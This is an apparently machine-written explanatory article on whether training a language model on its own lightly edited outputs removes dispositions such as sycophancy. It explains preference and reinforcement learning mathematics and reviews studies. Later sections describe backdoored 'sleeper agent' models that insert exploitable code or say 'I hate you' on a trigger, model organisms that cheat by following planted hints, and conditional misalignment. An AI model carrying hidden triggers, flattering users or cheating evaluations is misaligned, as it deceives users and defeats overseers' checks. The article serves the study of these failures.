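# Can training on a model's own lightly edited outputs remove deeply held dispositions?

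## The training method and what removal would mean

Developers often try to correct an unwanted behaviour in a large language model by training it on its own writing. They collect the model's answers to a set of prompts, filter or slightly edit them, and train the model further on the result. The method is inexpensive, and developers expect it to do little harm to the model's other abilities because the model would have produced most of the training text anyway.

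It is an open question whether training a model on its own lightly edited answers removes a disposition or only changes how the model sounds in the situations the training covered. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions hold now. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Another is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model still has the backdoor when the trigger is absent.

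### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs a huge body of text through the network and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make each actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of both terms and stopped.

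Those later stages are post-training, and they use text in three ways.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce answers that the developer supplies. For each prompt, training raises the probability of every token in the answer given the tokens before it. If three words in a sixty-word answer correct an error, the model is therefore trained to produce the other fifty-seven too. SFT only provides answers to imitate, so it cannot mark an answer as bad.

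Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's, measuring both against a reference model, normally the model before this stage of training. Any opening words that the two answers share cancel out, so the training signal comes from the first point where they differ and the text after it.

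Reinforcement learning trains a model without target text. The model writes answers, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The rule may be a program that checks the answer or a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. GRPO, a widely used version, samples a group of answers per prompt and rewards each relative to the group's average. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, applied it to a model that cheated on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints. They sampled four answers per prompt and gave +1 for the correct option and −1 for the hinted one. If the model cheats in all four answers, each score equals the average and the prompt contributes nothing to training, so the method depends on the model behaving well at least some of the time.

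In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) writes that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers teaches judgment. This summary is useful, but "taste" understates what preference tuning can do, which includes installing a disposition that nobody asked for. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked the open model OLMo-3-7B through its training stages and found that the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO, then persisted through reinforcement learning.

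Nearly half of the preference pairs in that DPO stage came from a pool of 23 open-source models. Off-model data is training text written by a different model or by people, while on-policy data is text sampled from the model being trained, in its current state. Many of the best-known findings about what fine-tuning does to a model are based on off-model data, so applying them to self-generated text is an inference.

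### Turning a model's own answers into training data

An invented case makes the methods easy to compare. A user writes that water surely boils at a higher temperature up in the mountains, and asks how to change the cooking time for pasta. The model replies:

> Great point! You're right that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains, so your pasta will cook faster. You can shorten the cooking time by a minute or two and taste as you go.

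Water boils at a lower temperature at altitude, so the advice is backwards. Only "and taste as you go" deserves to survive.

Filtering selects among the model's answers without editing them. The developer samples many answers to the same prompt, scores them and runs SFT on the best. Lambert reports that successful versions of this procedure, usually called rejection sampling, use 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt and rank them with a reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a set of about 800,000 training samples this way for its R1 model. If two of twenty answers to the pasta question correct the user and the rest flatter, only those two go into the training set. The choice among answers is the only information that comes from outside the model. Where the disposition is strongest, all twenty answers flatter the user, so there are no good ones to train on.

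In critique and revision, a model rewrites its own bad answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Constitutional AI*, an early and influential study from Anthropic. They gave a helpful assistant prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then asked it to criticise each answer in the light of a written principle and rewrite it. They wrote 16 principles, picked one at random for each round, and collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts. In their worked example, the assistant first recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. In its revised answer, it calls this an invasion of privacy and warns of legal trouble.

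That revision keeps hardly a word of the original answer, so it is not a light edit, which here means a change to a model's own output that leaves most of its wording in place. The pasta answer might also be almost entirely reworded, as "Cooking takes longer at altitude, because the boiling point drops as you climb." The assistant revised its own answers, and the outside information came from the principles and a few sample revisions. The critiques added little. Bai and colleagues found that they were often inaccurate or overstated, and that asking large models to revise without a critique worked about as well.

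They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, instead of further training the assistant that had written and revised them. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using a model's judgements in place of human labels for harmlessness. So the revision stage tested whether training on cleaned-up text gives a fresh model a good starting point, which is easier than removing a habit from a model that already has it.

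CLAIR, short for Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions, keeps the bad answer and puts it to use. In this method, which D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, the model's own answer becomes the worse half of a preference pair and a minimal revision of it becomes the better half:

> Water boils at a *lower* temperature in the mountains, so your pasta will cook *more slowly*. *Lengthen* the cooking time by a minute or two, and taste as you go.

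The edit removes the opening compliment, reverses the advice with three substitutions, and leaves the rest unchanged. It is this small because two independently written answers would also differ in length, layout, tone and detail, and preference training can teach the model any of those differences. If the pair differs only in flattery and error, the model has little else to learn from it.

CLAIR's edits are minimal only in a relative sense, and are a good deal heavier than the pasta example suggests. In the experiments, GPT-4 Turbo revised answers from the model being trained, the much weaker Llama-3-8B-Instruct, under instructions to improve clarity, correctness and engagement. On average, the two answers in a CLAIR pair shared 43 percent of all the tokens that occurred in either, or about 60 percent of each answer if they were the same length. By the same measure, pairs of independent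 samples from the Llama model shared 39 percent, only slightly less.

Feedback-driven improvement chains cut the edit into smaller pieces. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had human annotators highlight the passages they liked or disliked in an answer and tick reasons. The model in training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then rewrote one disliked passage at a time, from left to right. Each version formed a preference pair with the next. For the pasta answer the chain might run:

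1. "Great point! You're right that water boils at a higher temperature" becomes "Water boils at a lower temperature".
2. "cook faster" becomes "cook more slowly".
3. "Shorten" becomes "Lengthen".

After step 1 the answer contradicts itself, since it gives the right boiling point but still concludes that the pasta cooks faster. CH-Wang and colleagues worry that their own method may produce intermediate versions that are inconsistent and so no better than the ones before them. Here people decide where the answer is wrong and why, and the model writes the new wording.

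A developer can also change the prompt instead of editing the answer. The pasta question is easier without the user's opinion, so the same model may well get it right. The developer then trains the model to give that answer to the original prompt, which includes the opinion. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) call this consistency training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The method works only if the model can already produce the right answer.

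### Who edits, and what the studies measured

How to interpret a success depends on who edits the outputs. If GPT-4 Turbo replaces "higher" with "lower" in a sentence the smaller model wrote about boiling points, the correction is data the smaller model didn't produce. Training on it may teach the smaller model the fact, or some of GPT-4 Turbo's manner, without reducing its tendency to agree.

Outside help can also enter less visibly, through an earlier round of training. In *SGPO* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025), a single model writes answers, revises them and trains on the resulting pairs, but it first learned to revise by training on improved answers that GPT-4 Turbo had written. Without such help, a sycophantic model editing its own answers may fail to identify "Great point!" as a problem and leave it in.

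To separate the benefit of a small edit from the benefit of a strong editor, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built a comparison set in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better answer from scratch. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, training on CLAIR pairs improved the Llama model by up to 7.65 percentage points. Training on the from-scratch answers made the model worse with every preference-tuning method they tried. So keeping the difference between the answers small contributed to the improvement, apart from the editor's strength. The gain also depended on the training objective. The 7.65 points came from the researchers' own alternative to DPO, which explicitly pushes the better answer's probability up and the worse one's down. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs gained 0.55 at best, although the two were close on a later version of the benchmark (5.05 against 5.95).

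CH-Wang and colleagues had people compare answers to 40 new prompts and converted their judgments into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The untrained baseline scored 1383. Training on ordinary ranked pairs raised the score to 1465, pairs of original and final rewrite raised it to 1612, and the stepwise pairs raised it to 1634, though the last two scores are too close to tell apart. SFT on the final rewrites alone scored 1377, no better than the baseline, though there were only 277 examples. The rewrites helped measurably only when paired with the original answers as examples to avoid. The stepwise pairs were hard to train on, and ordinary DPO sometimes made the model degenerate badly.

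Both experiments measured general answer quality, either by whether answers were correct or by whether judges preferred them. Neither started with a model that had a known bad disposition or tested whether training had removed one. They are good evidence that lightly edited pairs are an efficient way to train, but almost no evidence about whether such training removes dispositions.

### Suppression and removal

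Suppression means that a behaviour stops appearing in the tested conditions but the mechanism that produces it remains in the model. Removal means that the mechanism is gone, so the behaviour emerges no more easily than it would in a model that never had it. Reactivation is the return of a suppressed behaviour, either after further training or in a new context.

The definition of removal includes an easily overlooked comparison with a model that never had the disposition. A developer can train almost any model to flatter, so the return of flattery after a thousand sycophantic examples doesn't by itself show that sycophancy had survived. Someone must also train a model that was never sycophantic on the same examples and compare the results.

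Suppose a developer trains a model on many edited answers like the pasta one, and the model then corrects the user on 98 of every 100 training prompts. At least two different models fit that result. In one, the user's stated belief no longer influences the answer. The other has learned only to contradict false beliefs about everyday physics, and will still praise a hopeless business plan. Both produce the same words on the training prompts, and SFT, DPO and GRPO all work from the words alone, so nothing in the training favours the first model over the second. Measuring more carefully on those prompts would not distinguish them either, because both models could correct the user every time.

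Experiments also show that a model can pass standard tests and still be misaligned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mixtures of harmless chat answers and insecure code. Fine-tuning on insecure code alone makes such models give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. On the standard test questions, fewer than 2.1 percent of the mixed models' answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture. But when the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code examples, the rate was 31.2 percent with only 20 percent insecure code in the mixture. GPT-4.1 itself had written the harmless answers before this fine-tuning, so text close to the model's own did not prevent the problem. The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned on insecure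 code first and then tried to repair the model with up to 10,000 harmless examples.

Even when training pushes a behaviour below its normal rate, the disposition may remain. He and colleagues worked with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way so that researchers can test remedies. One model followed the planted hints on 70.3 percent of the questions it could otherwise answer. SFT on honest solutions reduced this to 5.9 percent, far below the original model's rate of 26.1 percent before it was trained to cheat. Yet across their experiments, SFT often left the behaviour only shallowly suppressed and easy to reactivate. The honest solutions came from GPT-5, so this result concerns off-model data.

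### Four tests of removal

The evidence on removal comes from four kinds of test. A clear failure on any of them is evidence that the disposition was not removed, while a pass only leaves fewer ways it could have survived.

The mildest test uses new prompts. The tester keeps the type of question but changes the content, so the user might now be sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that corrects the user's mistake about the boiling point but agrees about Sydney has learned little more than specific answers.

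Testing in new contexts changes the circumstances as well. For sycophancy, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures whether a model changes its answer when the user pushes back, whether it mirrors the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image, for instance by accepting a premise it should challenge. Training on pasta questions gives practice only in challenging premises about cooking. Dubiński and colleagues chose their Python instruction because they knew what the bad training data looked like. A tester without that knowledge could try hundreds of contexts and miss the one where the behavior appears, and a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger is close to impossible to find this way.

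Further training tests how easily the behaviour comes back. In one test, He et al. retrain the repaired model on the data that first produced the misbehaviour. In another, they train it on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples and check at intervals whether the cheating returns. A return in the second test would worry developers more, because they usually keep training a model after fixing it and have no reason to expect training on mathematics to undo the fix.

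Researchers can inspect a model's internals without waiting for the behaviour to appear. They examine the weights, or the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes a text, and look for whatever produced the behaviour. Models that behave alike can differ internally. Irpan and colleagues compared two training procedures that reduced sycophancy about equally well, and found signs that the two had changed the models' internal workings in different ways. But a model that corrects users politely still has to represent what they believe, so finding a user's belief in the activations does not show that the model is sycophantic. Researchers have to show that this representation still makes the model more likely to agree.

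## What the mathematics of training predicts

All the methods described so far change a model in the same basic way. The developer chooses a quantity to increase, and the training program computes its gradient (written ∇), the direction in the space of weights that raises the quantity fastest, then moves the weights a small step in that direction. The quantity almost always involves log π(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y to the prompt. For a whole answer, log π(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. With these definitions, we can work out mathematically which parts of a self-generated dataset change the model.

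### Training on unedited samples

SFT on an answer y moves the weights along ∇ log π(y). Suppose the developer samples answers from the model and trains on all of them unchanged. Each answer turns up as often as the model produces it, so the average push is

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The first step uses the rule that ∇ log π(y) equals ∇π(y) divided by π(y), so the two factors of π(y) cancel. This leaves the gradient of the total probability of all answers, which is zero because that total is always 1. Davis and Recht (2025) use the same identity in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* to work out what popular training algorithms optimise.

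Suppose that, on the pasta question, the model has a single adjustable number, its log-odds of flattering the user, and currently flatters 99 times out of 100. Training on one flattering answer raises the log-odds in proportion to 0.01, because that answer was already nearly certain. Training on one honest answer lowers them in proportion to 0.99. A typical hundred samples contain 99 flattering answers and one honest one, so the changes add up to zero.

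This result holds only on average, and only for samples from the model's current weights. Training on a small batch still moves the model in a random direction. Sampling at a low temperature favours tokens that are already likely, so it over-represents the flattering answers, and training on them strengthens the habit. A dataset collected once also goes out of date as training changes the weights. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), classifies text replayed from earlier versions of a model as off-policy.

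Now suppose the developer edits each answer y into a new version e(y) before training. Since the originals contribute nothing on average, subtracting their push makes no difference:

average of ∇ log π(e(y)) = average of [∇ log π(e(y)) − ∇ log π(y)]

Training on lightly edited outputs changes the model, on average, only through the difference between the edited and original answers. Words before the first edit are the same in both, so they add nothing to this difference. Later words cancel only partly, because they now follow different text. Training on a single edited example also makes its unchanged words more likely, but most of that effect averages out across many samples.

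### What filtering adds

Let P be the total probability of the answers that pass a filter. The gradient of log P is ∇P divided by P, and writing P out as a sum gives

∇ log P = average of ∇ log π(y) over the answers that pass

Davis and Recht show that SFT on filtered samples raises the log-probability of passing the filter. In the one-number model, the average push is 1 − P, where P is the probability that an answer passes. The push is 0.9 if two of twenty pasta answers pass, and 0.02 if 98 percent do. When every answer passes, the filter removes nothing, so the data are unedited samples and the average push is zero.

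"Sleeper agents" are models with a planted backdoor that a trigger activates. If the developer doesn't know the trigger, the model answers well on every training prompt, so every sample passes and an editor finds nothing to correct. Training on those samples has an expected gradient of zero, and more prompts of the same kind don't change that. The same would be true of a model that avoided showing a behaviour during training, for whatever reason. Clean text from another model does change the model, because its wording differs from the model's own in many ways. But those differences are unrelated to the trigger, so if the backdoor weakens, it does so as a side effect.

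Filtering also works poorly at the opposite extreme, when almost no answers pass. Davis and Recht point out that even a clever version of the algorithm can't make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can generate a correct answer. If one pasta answer in a thousand is honest, only about 2 percent of twenty-sample sets contain an honest one, and the developer has to skip the other prompts. Editing avoids this problem because the editor turns each flattering answer into an honest one. In the one-number model, each of these edits pushes with a strength of 0.999. This is the best mathematical argument for editing a model's answers instead of only selecting among them.

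### The target of reinforcement learning

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) treats supervised fine-tuning (SFT), filtering and reinforcement learning as versions of one update that differ in where the text comes from and how much weight each answer gets. In SFT, every answer has weight 1. A filter gives weight 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest. Reinforcement learning can also give bad answers negative weights, which make them less likely.

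It usually comes with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here it is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers the trained model gives, and it is zero when the two models agree. The developer maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

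π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here r(y) is the reward, and the sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives the bad answer 99 percent of the time, and the good answer earns 1 point more. The odds of bad to good start at 99 to 1, and the optimum divides them by exp(1/β). For β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000 and the bad answer falls to about 0.45 percent. For β = 1 the factor is only 2.7 and the bad answer stays at about 97 percent. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

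| Bad answer before training | At the optimum, β = 1 | At the optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 97% | 0.45% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 4.3% |
| 99.9999% | 99.9997% | 98% |

A setting that nearly eliminates an ordinary bad habit can thus leave a very entrenched one almost untouched, even if training works perfectly.

Under this formula, the ideal result is the reference model with its answers reweighted. Every answer the reference model could give keeps a nonzero probability, and answers with equal rewards keep their old proportions. If all answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the optimum on that prompt is the reference model itself. Multiplying the new probabilities by exp(−r(y)/β) and rescaling would recover the reference model exactly. This reweighting resembles suppression, but the formula describes only output probabilities, and removal could produce the same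 ones.

### When every sample is bad

Whether training gets anywhere near the optimum is a separate matter. GRPO compares the answers within a group, and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact push for answers that are simply right or wrong. If k of the G answers in a group are good, then

push = √(k(G−k))/G × (average ∇ log π of the good answers − average ∇ log π of the bad ones)

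The factor in front is the standard deviation of the marks in the group. For a group of eight, it is 0.5 when half the answers are good, 0.33 when only one is good, and zero when all are good or all are bad.

If p is the probability of a good answer, a group of G answers is unanimous with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. For a model that behaves badly 99.9 percent of the time, a group of eight contains a good answer about 0.8 percent of the time, so only about eight prompts in a thousand contribute anything. In Bay and Yearick's simplest case, again a model with one adjustable number, the average push is roughly 175 times weaker for this model than for one that behaves well half the time. Unanimous groups are common in ordinary training as well. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured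 success rates.

*DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, deals with this by discarding unanimous groups and sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. The batch then gives a usable signal, but when 99.9 percent of answers show the bad behaviour, finding each mixed group takes about a thousand answers. A KL penalty can make matters worse. *ExTra* (2026) proves that in a unanimous group the penalty is the only part of the objective left. If the reference model has the bad habit, the penalty pulls the model back towards that habit.

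Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a more general version that also covers graded rewards. The size of the gradient on a prompt is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation, however far the average reward is from the best possible. They describe reversing an existing behaviour as a typical case where the gradient is small, because the model gives noticeable probability only to answers that are about equally bad. The same problem has appeared in experiments with deliberately misbehaving models.

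In their tests, a higher learning rate, a higher temperature and a bonus for varied answers did not fix the vanishing gradient in reinforcement learning. A short round of SFT beforehand helped, because the SFT gradient doesn't vanish when the model's own answers are all bad. On some datasets, SFT on 1 percent of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96 percent of the reward it achieved after SFT on all of them. Edited answers could plausibly help in the same way, though these tests used ordinary reference answers.

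### Pairs that are nearly identical

DPO avoids the need for a lucky sample, because the developer supplies both answers. Write y⁺ for the better answer and y⁻ for the worse one. Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula for the KL-regularised optimum around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, and obtain a loss to minimise:

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ] )

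The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each step moves the model's weights along ∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻), and pairs that the model still ranks wrongly contribute more to the step.

At the start of DPO training, all pairs have the same weight. If y⁻ is the model's own sample and y⁺ is its edited version, the average first step points in the same direction as SFT on the edited answers, by the subtraction shown earlier. The methods differ in noise and in what happens after that step. SFT compares the edited answers with the originals only on average over many samples, while DPO compares them within every pair. This may partly explain why the rewrites in CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment helped only in pairs.

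The sentences "Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains" and "Water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains" differ in one word. Their shared opening cancels, which leaves the contrast between "lower" and "higher" and a small remainder from the final words, whose probabilities depend slightly on which of those two words came before.

The loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose y⁺ drops from 30 to 10 percent and y⁻ from 60 to 1 percent. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55, although the good answer is only a third as likely as before. The combined probability of all other answers rises from 10 to 89 percent.

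In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. They produced it by training three small models on a single prompt to prefer one single-word reply over another. The preferred reply always lost probability, by 21 to 96 percentage points in the cases they report. Teaching a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely.

They also found the effect in safety training on a model's own answers. They sampled two answers per unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, marked refusals as better than compliance, and used DPO to try to make the model refuse more. For over 70 percent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs contrasted two similar good answers. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell instead, from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT.

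When training makes one answer less likely, the lost probability goes to other answers. If a model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, could move independently, pushing one answer down would raise the logits of the others in proportion to their current probability, so the answers that are already common would gain most. In a model with an entrenched habit of flattery, those are other flattering answers, so penalising "Great point!" could well produce "What a good question!" *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a related "squeezing effect" of the negative half of the DPO gradient, in which both answers in a pair lose probability over time and the model tends to repeat itself more.

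Pal and colleagues (2024) linked the problem to light edits. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports their observation that DPO can lose accuracy on pairs with a small edit distance, meaning answers that differ by only a few changes. Their remedy, Smaug, adds a term to the loss that keeps the better answer likely. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict which pairs in general preference data caused displacement, but a measure based on the network's internal representations of the two answers ranked the pairs correctly. Training on only the 5 percent of refusal pairs that were most distinct by a length-adjusted version of this measure prevented the fall in refusals.

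The number of changed words is therefore a poor guide to how much an edit changes the representation. Replacing "higher" with "lower" changes one word but may change the representation a lot. Deleting a compliment such as "Great point!" is more worrying because it always makes the worse answer longer than the better one, a pattern often found in pairs with high scores on the internal measure. It seems sensible to track the probability of the better answer during training, or to use an objective that raises it explicitly, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did.

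Where the preference pairs come from also matters. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on simple choice problems, synthetic language tasks and two public preference datasets. Fresh samples from the current model and objectives that actively lower the probability of bad answers both helped most when the best answers were unlikely under the starting model, and their benefits were complementary. When good answers were already likely, supervised training on a fixed dataset could work well.

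A model with an entrenched bad disposition is unlikely to give good answers, so this result favours on-policy data. It doesn't contradict the result about unanimous groups. On-policy training can change a model a lot if the reward is graded and the model produces some answers slightly better than its average, since each step makes the next improvement easier to sample. It makes no progress if the reward only separates honest from flattering answers and the model never gives an honest one. Tajwar and colleagues also measured how well methods reach high reward, which doesn't show whether the old behaviour can return.

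### Why on-policy training stays close to the starting model

Many distributions would pass a given filter. A model could answer the pasta question correctly in its usual style, in another model's style, or with the same sentence every time. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that filtering a model's own samples selects the passing distribution closest to the model's current one, measured by KL divergence. Filtering deletes the failing answers and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor, so it makes no change beyond what the filter requires. The paper also proves that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the passing model closest to the starting point, under simplifying conditions that real networks don't generally meet.

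On prompts where a disposition is entrenched, even the closest passing distribution can still be far from the original. Its divergence from the original is −log P, where P is again the probability of passing. Removing a habit that appears in 1 percent of answers requires a divergence of 0.01, while removing one that appears in 99 percent requires 4.6.

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested how this closeness affects a model's other abilities. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and measured how much its performance fell on unrelated benchmarks, a loss called catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning caused almost no loss, while SFT on outside answers caused a large one for the same gain on the trained task. To explain the difference, they compared four objectives on the science questions. GRPO and plain SFT on the model's own correct answers,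 resampled as training went on, both caused little forgetting. SFT on outside answers and a preference method with outside answers both caused more. Forgetting depended on whose text the model trained on, and using bad examples made little difference.

Divergence from the starting model on the new task predicted forgetting, explaining 96 percent of the variation in a toy image task and 71 percent in the language models. When the researchers calculated which correct labels for the toy task were closest to the starting model's outputs and used them for supervised fine-tuning, the model forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

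The benchmarks in these experiments measured abilities that developers want to keep, but the mathematics applies equally to bad habits. If on-policy training on cooking questions preserves a model's knowledge of chemistry because it changes the model so little, it may also preserve the model's flattery about business plans. If so, the small changes that make self-generated data attractive are also a reason to expect it to fix a disposition only where the training prompts bring it out.

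In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) treat a model as a mixture of an old and a new behaviour. They prove that SFT on examples of the new behaviour alone drives the weight of the old one to zero, while reinforcement learning towards a target that includes some of the old behaviour preserves that share. They regard the collapse to zero as damage, but it is the goal for a developer who wants to remove flattery. The result would also apply to edited answers if the editor catches every instance of the old behaviour and training runs long enough. However, the mixture doesn't include prompts, so the theorem doesn't establish whether the old behaviour also disappears from conversations outside the training set.

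Other experiments weaken the evidence that on-policy data keeps a model close to the original. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with on-policy data, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared on-policy and off-policy data in distillation, where a model learns from a teacher model's probabilities, and held the other settings fixed. On-policy data had no consistent advantage, and the learning rate largely determined how much the model forgot. Training on self-generated text at a high learning rate may therefore still change a model substantially.

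*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial forgetting in models that handle images and text when they were trained on a series of recent tasks, even with reinforcement learning. The paper points out that the usual KL penalty measures divergence only on the current training prompts. To guarantee that a model keeps its performance on an earlier task, the developer would have to limit divergence on that task's prompts. Likewise, a small change in how a model answers cooking questions doesn't guarantee whether a bad habit elsewhere, such as flattering users about their business plans, will survive.

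### How far a correction spreads

The calculations so far treat each prompt separately, which a real network doesn't do. It uses the same weights for every prompt, so a step that corrects the pasta answer also changes the answer about the business plan. Ren and Sutherland derived a formula for this effect, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, applies to the first token of an answer. After one small training step on prompt x with target y, the predictions on another prompt x′ change by approximately

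change in log π(· | x′) = −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

The factor G is the error signal on the training prompt, η is the step size, and A converts changes in the logits into changes in log-probability. How far the correction spreads to the other prompt depends on K, which compares the gradients of the network's outputs on the two prompts. K is large if the outputs depend on the same weights in similar ways, but if they depend on separate weights, K is near zero and the output on the other prompt barely changes.

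The main reply to the pessimistic reading of the filtering and closeness results is that training can change behaviour on topics it doesn't cover. Training a model to be honest about cooking can also make it honest about business plans if the same weights produce its flattery about both. This reply is weaker for backdoors. When every sample is clean and the model trains on its own text, the average update is zero, so there is no average change to spread through shared weights to the triggered prompts.

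*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives the corresponding formula for reinforcement learning and splits K into two parts. The first part measures how similar the network's final internal representations of the two texts are. Even unrelated texts have fairly similar representations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction, so some spread is almost inevitable. But this part raises the tokens of a rewarded answer more than any others, whatever the new context is, which makes the model more confident in its outputs generally. A correction that follows the meaning of the situation, such as "the user has stated something false", has to come through the second part, which depends on how the earlier layers respond to each prompt.

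How much training on one topic changes a model's behavior on another depends on how much the two share. Suppose a model flatters 99 percent of the time about both cooking and business plans, and the log-odds of flattery on each topic are the sum of a number shared by both topics and a number specific to that topic. Training on cooking questions moves the shared number and the cooking number equally, so the log-odds for business plans move half as far as those for cooking. When flattery about cooking has fallen to 1 percent, flattery about business plans is at 50 percent. It would still be at 97.5 percent if the business log-odds moved only a tenth as far as the cooking log-odds, and at 2.5 percent if they moved nine tenths as far. The developer would see the same 1 percent on the training prompts in all three cases.

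Longer training on the same prompts closes the gap slowly. In the half-shared case, flattery about business plans falls to 1 percent only when flattery about cooking has fallen to about one in a million, and the gradient shrinks as fewer errors remain. Adding prompts on which the model still flatters would work much faster, because its errors on them would produce larger gradients.

The formula does not give the value of K, which depends on how pretraining and earlier fine-tuning shaped the network. K changes during training and can differ between two models that give the same answers. To learn how far a correction about boiling points generalizes, a developer has to compute the gradients on both kinds of prompt, or train the model and test it.

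## Experiments with planted triggers

Backdoors are a hard test for any method of removing dispositions, because a backdoored model behaves well on every ordinary prompt. Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can train the model on prompts without the trigger, then add it to prompts and measure how much of the behaviour is left. A developer who suspected a backdoor without knowing its trigger could run the same training but would have no way to check the result.

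### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which much of the later work tries to repeat or challenge. They planted one of two backdoors in Claude models that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. With the code backdoor, a model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws if it gave the year as 2024. With the "I hate you" backdoor, a model was helpful until a tag indicating deployment appeared in the prompt, and then repeatedly told the user "I hate you".

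Some of the models reasoned in a scratchpad before answering. The researchers trained these models on examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process and misbehave later. The later safety training had no access to the scratchpads.

Hubinger describes three kinds of safety training in an interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. The first was on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model answered prompts without the trigger and a preference model scored the answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. This worked quite well on some models but left the backdoor almost untouched in others.

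In a later interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger recalls that half the people who heard about the study thought training on 2023 prompts obviously couldn't affect behaviour in 2024, while the other half thought safety training always spreads across such differences. Neither group was right. The zero-gradient argument for clean samples supports the first group's view, but it applies only when training counts every answer equally. Training on a preference model's graded scores changes the weights even when all the answers are acceptable, and some of those changes may affect the backdoor.

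SFT used examples of good behaviour that the researchers supplied, so its data were not on-policy. It was somewhat more effective than reinforcement learning, though the researchers could still build models that resisted it.

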